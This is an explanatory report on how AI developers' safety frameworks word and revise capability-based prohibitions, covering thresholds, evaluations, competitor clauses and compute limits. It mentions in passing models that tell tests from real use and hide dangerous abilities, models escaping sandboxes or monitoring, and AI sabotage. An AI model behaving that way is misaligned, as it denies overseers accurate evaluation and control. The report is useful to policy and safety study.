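# Capability-based prohibitions in AI developers' safety frameworks, and how they are revised

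## Safety frameworks and the terms they use

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it decides whether a model (a trained AI program, such as the one behind a chatbot) is too dangerous to train, use or release. The developer usually names some dangerous abilities, explains how it will test for them, and commits to protective measures, or to stopping, if the tests find them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

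Many frameworks contain capability-based prohibitions, which are commitments not to build, use or release a system that has a named ability. In the early frameworks these prohibitions are conditional, and lapse once the developer has put in place the protections it specified. Anthropic wrote in its first policy that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe.

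### How the frameworks came about

The idea for these frameworks came from outside the companies. ARC Evals (now called METR), a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, developed it in 2023 with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state which abilities they could not yet handle safely, what protections they would need, how they would test, and whether they were prepared to pause. From the start, the proposal also called for accountability, including making sure that changes to a policy "don't happen in a rushed or opaque way".

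Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens (Anthropic, 2023). A chess program is at level 1. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Anthropic took catastrophe to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company did not define level 4 but committed to do so before training any level 3 model. It also committed to pause whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements.

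OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which has four risk categories, each graded from low to critical: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy.

Governments then turned the practice into something like a norm. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary pledges. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework and set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "intolerable". The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. The UK government said the deadline was the next summit, in France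 in early 2025.

That sentence is strong, but the document lets each signatory set its own thresholds, which may be defined by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the protections in place or by where the model is used. Signatories may also let their approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* (2024) reports a more basic criticism of voluntary testing from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who said that existing tests are easy to manipulate and that testing means little unless somebody has the power to block a release.

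By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories are not among them (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai). METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in only eight. All twelve have provisions for updating the framework, and developers use them. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of versions, lists eight successors to Anthropic's 2023 framework, five of them from 2026. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so some of this is no longer purely voluntary.

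### The terms, in one example

Suppose a company has trained a model that might help a novice, someone with no security training, break into a hospital's network and shut it down.

The *capability* is what the model can do, or can help a person do, whether or not it normally agrees to. Under Anthropic's 2023 definition, a model counts as level 3 if it already has the dangerous ability, or if further work costing less than 1% of the original training would bring the ability out. Anthropic noted that this budget is almost certainly enough to remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. So if the hospital model refuses to help the novice, but retraining within that budget would make it cooperate, it has the capability.

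A *capability threshold* is a described level of ability at which the developer has to respond. OpenAI's 2023 levels for cybersecurity are an example. The right-hand column applies to the model's score with protections on.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with side tasks, such as translation or data analysis | Release it |
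| Medium | Makes operators much faster (for example, more than twice as fast) at key steps of an attack | Release it |
| High | Finds and develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out such an operation from a detailed plan | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Builds working attacks on previously unknown flaws in any software without human help, or devises and executes a novel attack from a general goal | Neither release it nor develop it further |

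In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the High and Critical levels trigger a response. Novices are mentioned at the High level. OpenAI reasoned that exploits of this kind are scarce, and that a model able to produce them would be useful to people of many skill levels.

Thresholds of this sort usually measure how much danger a model adds, so the result depends on the baseline. Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. Otherwise, each developer could cite its rivals' dangerous models to argue that its own added no danger.

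An *evaluation* is a test of whether the model has the capability. Ideally, the company would give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then count how many in each group managed to disable a hospital. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it. One example from OpenAI is a hacking contest in which some participants can use ChatGPT, equipped to run commands on a deliberately vulnerable machine, and testers measure how much their scores rise. Simpler tests put questions to the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the early policies, wrote in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that most tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably some distance from the threshold. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised similar problems.

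A model's failure on a test is informative only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, for example by writing better prompts, giving it tools or retraining it for the task. OpenAI committed to testing versions tuned for the misuse in question, without protections. Anthropic conceded that nobody can currently put a true upper bound on what a model can do, and this seems to be the weakest part of the scheme. METR found an elicitation commitment in only seven of the twelve frameworks. The problem has also got worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

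A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the risk from a capability without necessarily removing the capability. In the hospital example, the company might train the model to refuse harmful requests, scan conversations for signs of an attack, or admit only vetted users. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could undo the refusal training.

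### From test to decision

Developers usually test the model, compare the result with the threshold, and then either apply safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic's 2023 framework is the more detailed of the two early ones. Under it, the company would test every three months and also each time "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training a model of the same ability would have taken without any improvements in technique, so a better training method counts as additional computing power. Anthropic set its tests to trigger below the level of ability it was worried about, aiming for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that a model could not pass that level between two tests.

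If a test was triggered and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would put them in place and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would develop new tests and update the policy. If it found that the model was close to the next level, it would not resume training until it had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

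OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after safeguards. If a model scored High before safeguards, OpenAI had to tighten security and could not release the model, but could keep developing it. It could release the model once safeguards brought the score down to Medium, and restricting access to trusted users could be enough to do that. The prohibition therefore lasted until the company was satisfied with its own safeguards. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers in 2025 could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

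Companies' own people ultimately decide whether the requirements of their frameworks have been met. At OpenAI in 2023, a Preparedness team ran the tests and reported monthly to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appointed. The group made recommendations, the chief executive or a designee made the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI stated that leadership could also decide without the advisory group. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust. No outside body could veto a release under either arrangement. Frameworks have since become fuller, but the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute,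 found that those of the leading companies still sometimes lacked clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

### Why "if-then" and not "stop now"

Amodei (2023) described Anthropic's levels as having an "if-then" structure in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*: if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, then the company will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. Any promise with this structure, including the commitments above, is an if-then commitment. For the hospital model, it would read: if a model can take a novice through a serious cyberattack, then we will not release it until determined users reliably fail to get that help from it.

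Some people worried about AI wanted an immediate halt, and Karnofsky, one of the main advocates of if-then commitments, partly agreed. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90% if developers soon built AI powerful enough for this on the current path. He wrote that the world would pause if everyone shared his views. They did not, but he thought a conditional pause could win over people who would never agree to an unconditional one. People who think dangerous capabilities are decades away lose little by agreeing to stop if they appear, and those who expect them next year also expect the pause to start then.

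He also feared that a partial halt could lead to faster progress than no halt. A government might ban large training runs but not other improvements, and developers would then find new methods that the ban did not technically cover. In *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic argued that a company has a strong commercial reason to solve a safety problem if it cannot proceed until it does.

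Karnofsky had disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, and one commenter asked how much this explained his conclusion. Another objected, citing surveys in which the public seemed willing to support an enforced global pause. METR edited its page in October 2023 after readers worried that it presented conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that could be achieved globally and reliably.

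The advocates were right about adoption, as sixteen companies had signed up about eight months after the first framework appeared. Adoption does not show that the promises restrain anyone, and the early texts already allowed exceptions. METR suggested that a developer might exceed its own limits if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and other remedies had failed, provided it openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic reserved a narrower exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly.

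A harder problem than rivals is how to word a promise not to build something so that it keeps its meaning as methods change. In one scenario in OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting a model and project that, with this technique, the next model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. A rule about what the model can do covers this case, unlike a rule about the size of training runs, but only if somebody tries the technique and the threshold still stands when they do. Such techniques matter because, as Bengio and colleagues find, improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. The company that made the promise also chooses the tests, words the thresholds and can rewrite both.

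## What developers say they will not build or release

A promise not to build or release a dangerous system has up to four parts. The act is what the developer promises not to do, such as training the model further, letting staff use it, offering it to customers or publishing its weights. The object is the capability that triggers the ban. The condition, if there is one, is what lifts the ban. The consequence is what the developer must do when a model turns out to have the capability.

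In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Critical level for cybersecurity includes a model that can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On its own, this line would let OpenAI resume before any safeguard was working, because a company can specify a standard just by writing it down. In another passage, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, but it doesn't define how much is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concludes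 that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### The current wordings

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all revised their frameworks in 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, the fourth version in two years according to the list on its *Frontier safety* page. Meta announced version 2 of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April and described it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as more rigorous than the original.

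OpenAI's text, from April 2025, is the oldest of the four. At that time the company had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026 it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Eight weeks later, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 text to explain that level. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

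The table shows the four parts for these developers, four of the twelve that METR listed in 2025. Meta's row is based on the company's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which applies its framework to a new model.

| Developer and version | Capability | Act restricted | What lifts the restriction | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025: High, biology and chemistry | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known weapons | Release to customers | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Secure the model during development and hold back release |
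| OpenAI, same version: Critical, cybersecurity | "Functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", without human help | Further development | "Specified" safeguards and security controls | "Halt further development" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026: known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" | None | Not applicable | "Maintain or improve on" its existing protections |
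| Anthropic, same version: "highly capable" models | Replacing its research staff, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Development and deployment, in some competitive situations only | Depends on the situation; for example, a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | "Delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026: misuse | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation | Release to customers | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level" | Draw up a response plan, usually with safeguards |
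| Google DeepMind, same version: AI research | Critical levels for machine learning research | Release and "high-risk internal deployment" | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level" | Draw up a response plan, usually with safeguards |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | "High risk" before safeguards | Release | Remaining risk "moderate or lower" | Define, apply and validate safeguards |

Of the rules in the table, only OpenAI's Critical level stops development because of a capability alone. Google DeepMind assesses whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough, but it does not apply this assessment to further development. Training can therefore continue above a critical level as long as the weights are secure enough. The company may judge them secure enough if they are as well protected as the weights of models with similar capabilities.

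The frameworks also differ on use by the company's own staff. Google DeepMind's misuse safeguards are meant for outside users, so it does not require them for internal use. It does require safeguards before high-risk internal use of a model that can speed up AI research, because such a model might do serious harm inside the company. OpenAI requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any model at its High level for cybersecurity. Its reason is that a model able to escape its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) or get past monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

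Publishing a model's weights is the hardest act to reverse, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Google DeepMind still allows it for models above a critical capability level, without the security it recommends, if it finds that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. OpenAI treats publication as a change that can require new testing, and says testers should then retrain the model as an attacker could.

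For each capability, Anthropic's policy instead lists what the company plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. For novel biological weapons, for example, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following these recommendations. Its February 2026 rewrite dropped the earlier commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did. In place of that commitment, the company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead.

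By late 2026 OpenAI had described practices that go further than its own framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review to move from research to staff use, and another to move from staff use to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain frontier training runs. These rules apply by stage, whether or not a model has been found to reach a named capability level, so they would catch dangers that nobody had thought to name. For now they appear only in blog posts, though OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify the practices for training.

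### What it takes to lift a ban

A developer can state the condition for lifting a prohibition as a list of required protections or as a standard that its argument for safety must meet. Anthropic started with lists but now prefers arguments for future models, because it found lists of controls "overly rigid". A list is easy to check, but it may require the wrong things by the time a model is built. An argument can take account of new attacks and defences, but it leaves more room for disagreement. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

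Google DeepMind weighs considerations that include how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, what other public models can do, and how often similar harms have happened before. The company describes this as partly subjective and says the response should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". It also sets "alert thresholds", early warnings that a model may soon reach a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, and the risk still seems acceptable, the company's response may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has proved too sensitive, but the same people judge the test, the risk, and the model's distance from the critical level. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* rated the update an improvement overall but found that the framework relies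 on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Developers have lifted these bans. In July 2026 Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger thezvi of the safety documents for that model's launch, notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of Google's thresholds.

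### Is any of the prohibitions absolute?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no absolute prohibitions in their frameworks, meaning none that would forbid a capability however good the safeguards were. OpenAI's restrictions at each Critical level apply only "until" a condition is met, and Google DeepMind gives conditions for accepting the risk at every level it defines. Meta's "high risk" threshold is also conditional, as the release of Muse Spark 1.1 shows.

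Making the promises conditional is reasonable because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's network can also help the hospital fix them, and a permanent ban would prevent both uses. OpenAI writes that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

A conditional prohibition can also work like an absolute one while nobody can meet the condition. If an OpenAI model had reached Critical in April 2025, the company would have had to stop, because it had not yet specified safeguards for that level, though OpenAI writes that specification itself. I think who controls the condition matters more than whether a ban is formally absolute, because a company that sets its own standard and judges its own compliance can end the ban whenever it is confident enough.

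### Pledges outside the frameworks

Some of the strongest language appears outside the frameworks. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. They called this a commitment that every leading developer should be willing to make.

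The post forbids building superintelligence unless people stay in control, so the prohibition is less absolute than it sounds. The post does not define superintelligence, provide a test for whether people are in control, or name anyone to decide. It also gives no consequence for a model that comes close.

Altman and Brockman go beyond the frameworks by arguing that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what its makers intend, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This would justify a limit even if developers fully succeeded in making AI well behaved, whereas in the frameworks good enough safeguards lift any ban. Yet Altman and Brockman also want the limit to move as confidence in safety techniques grows and people become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal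 "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

The part closest to a working rule concerns the first of several proposed capability thresholds. To pass it, a developer would mainly have to show that its models are monitorable, meaning overseers can reliably detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. OpenAI chose this criterion because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

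### Five ways to name a capability

A rule of this kind needs a criterion for when a model has reached the threshold. Developers have used or proposed at least five: a test score, how the model was trained, a task it can do, the person it helps or replaces, and the harm it could cause.

**Test score.** In the November 2026 post, OpenAI proposed to base shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

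perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 1/5, perplexity falls to 5, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

Perplexity values are open to dispute because there is no agreed way to compute them. The result depends on the passage and on how the developer splits text into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. He also accepted that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model may fail a problem when it answers at once but solve it by working through the steps, with the same perplexity in both cases. The published values come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders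 cannot verify them.

OpenAI gives test scores a smaller role in its framework. It sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, and a score above a threshold is a sign that a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence, including how reliable the test is, and can ask for deeper studies such as laboratory trials.

Some developers' safety rules depend on the method or size of training. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety documentation cover "any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and a reward signal strengthens what works. Anthropic's schedule required testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic kept that trigger but replaced the three-month testing interval with six months of accumulated improvements made after the initial training.

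A developer knows before training begins how it will train a model and roughly how much computing power it will use, so a rule based on these facts can apply before any dangerous ability exists. However, these facts are a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be. In 2025, OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. This may be why both companies use training to decide when to check a model, but use other criteria to decide whether it is dangerous.

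**Task.** One version of OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, can engineer or synthesize a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The definition applies however the model was trained and whatever its size. In practice, testers can only approximate the full task, as with the hospital attack. For cybersecurity, they must also decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

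Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can stand in for a rare expert. The policy describes a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes. A model meets the threshold if it lets this team design and deploy a weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, when the team would otherwise need one. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

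This wording addresses what currently prevents the attack, a shortage of people who know how to carry it out. Like other measures of added danger, it depends on a baseline, which can drift. Once every student uses AI, a new model may seem to add little. Both companies therefore fix the baseline in the past. Anthropic compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI, for its High level in biology, compares with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Thresholds for AI research often use the same method. For example, Anthropic asks whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers.

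One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could plausibly commit irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The threshold depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do. It applies only to systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that people rely on heavily, so the same model could be below the threshold in a chat window and above it when it helps train its successor.

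A harm-based wording is the least likely to miss a new route to disaster, because it makes no assumption about the route. It is also the hardest to apply, because the developer has to forecast a chain of events. Google DeepMind starts from harms and derives capabilities it can test for. It analyses the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines each critical level as the minimum set of capabilities needed for one of them.

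Most real thresholds mix these approaches. OpenAI's High level for biology specifies a person (anyone with basic relevant training), a task (creating a known biological or chemical threat) and a baseline (the tools available in 2021). OpenAI considers harm earlier, when it decides which capabilities to track. A capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, on roughly the scale that Anthropic called a catastrophe in 2023. The capability must also be measurable, the outcome must be impossible with older tools, and the harm must be immediate or irreparable. In 2025, OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and moved it from the framework to its product rules. The criteria exclude serious dangers that develop slowly or that nobody knows how to measure, although OpenAI keeps a second list of capabilities for further research.

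### Competitor clauses

Some developers' commitments depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 clause allows it to relax its safeguards. Suppose another developer releases a model with a High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements for that capability, provided that

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
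- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model are less useful when an attacker can use another. If a rival's model will help anyone break into a hospital network, refusals by OpenAI's models may no longer protect the hospital, but they still inconvenience legitimate users.

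The weakest developer could end up setting the standard. Suppose three companies block 99%, 95% and 60% of attempts to get help with an attack. The strictest could argue that determined attackers already use the weakest model, so blocking 90% instead of 99% would add almost nothing to the total risk. The company in the middle could then make the same argument. Each step might pass OpenAI's test on its own, even as attackers get more tools to choose from. The requirement to stay above the rival only keeps safeguards from falling below the level of the least careful company. The public acknowledgement seems to me the most useful of the three conditions, because it would at least let outsiders see when safeguards start to weaken.

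OpenAI also lists the baseline risk from other companies' models, outside this clause, as a factor whenever its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind considers other public models when it decides whether to accept a risk of misuse. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Neither passage includes the three conditions in OpenAI's formal clause.

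Anthropic's 2026 clause works in the opposite direction. Rivals' behaviour creates an obligation to delay where there would otherwise be none. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and there are two situations in which the company commits to delay:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
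- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall level of protection.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to do so, though it may not delay.

Neither commitment to delay applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and one competitor lacks a strong safety case. Anthropic rewrote its policy with this situation in mind. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. From February to July 2026, Anthropic still described this situation as one that had not yet happened but looked likely.

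The argument is partly convincing. A company that kept a promise to stop alone could lose its position and give the world little extra time. A promise to match others gives rivals a reason to show that their models are safe, because doing so would bind Anthropic as well. But the obligation requires strong evidence, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgment. Companies guard information about their unreleased models, so the obligation may not take effect because nobody can establish the facts.

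Events in 2026 also suggest that a developer can stop alone more easily than the argument implies, at least for short periods. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom. Solving a hard safety problem might take much longer than a few weeks, so these cases do not show what would happen in a long pause. Anthropic's policy allows for a long pause, and states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where its competitor commitments do not apply.

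Anthropic also places some limits on using comparisons with competitors to justify its decisions. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If industry-wide risk is high and the comparison is part of the justification, the company must also explain how it made the comparison and what it did to press for regulation.

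### How much the wordings commit a company to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of framework texts. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

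Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice from any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
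| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Other industries have long experience with this, and a company could adopt many of their practices without waiting for new research. The typical company had no dedicated risk executive, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues apply the standard that a company that cannot achieve the required level of protection should pause development or deployment until it can. They found that most companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like a pause, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. This also affects the conditions for lifting restrictions, because a promise to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level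 means little until the company has said what it accepts. Stelling and colleagues also warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

The scores measure whether a commitment appears on paper, which may differ from what a company does, and scoring involves judgment, as the study acknowledges. Low scores are also expected in a field this young. The study predates the 2026 versions of the frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so Anthropic ranked first for a policy that still included its old commitment to pause. OpenAI's practice has changed more since then than its 2025 text has.

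Vague wording also has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company has promised to pause "as appropriate", it would be difficult to prove that it broke that promise. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, but the rule that halts development at Critical comes from its Preparedness Framework, so it is unclear whether the state could enforce that rule.

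## Why a named prohibition fails when another technique reaches the same result

A precise promise can stop preventing the harm it was meant to prevent, even if the developer keeps it. Suppose a developer promises never to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, because it believes that only models above that limit could shut down a hospital's network. Two years later, a model trained with less computing power than the limit can shut down the network because it reasons for longer and has better tools, so keeping the promise no longer protects the hospital.

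This is substitution: reaching the result a prohibition was meant to prevent by a route its wording does not cover. The argument that it will keep happening has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A prohibition picks out what it forbids by a description, such as a size of training run, a method or a test score.
2. The harm comes from a result, such as a disabled hospital network.
3. Some routes to that result do not fit the description.
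4. Developers find those routes through ordinary competition, without trying to evade anything.
5. So compliance with the prohibition gives less and less assurance that the result will not happen.

Every prohibition has to describe what it forbids, and the description determines how easily another technique can get around it. A limit on computing power leaves many more ways to reach the same result than a ban on any system that can disable a hospital network. This is the appeal of defining prohibited systems by what they can do.

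For most of the dangers that safety frameworks cover, the harm comes from the result rather than the method used to reach it. An attack harms patients in the same way however the attacker's model was built. But sometimes the method itself is dangerous. For example, a training run in which a model acts on live computer systems can do damage before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A rule about the method suits that case, because a developer that switches to a safer method achieves the rule's purpose.

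The best evidence on whether other techniques can reach the same result as a prohibited one concerns limits on training compute, the computing power used to train a model.

### What a limit on training compute misses

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), which gives its developer extra duties. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither rule addresses inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question or carries out a task. Both rules impose duties, not bans, but a ban defined by training compute would have the same gap.

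Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing such a line. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model (train it further on selected material), reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use an unusually large amount of computing power for inference, which is the only one of the four that needs no extra training.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They studied five kinds of improvement made after initial training: giving a model tools, prompting it better, writing programs that organise its work, choosing among several candidate answers, and fine-tuning it on better data. They compared the gains by expressing each in terms of training compute. If a model trained with compute C reaches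 a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These are some of the estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
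|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
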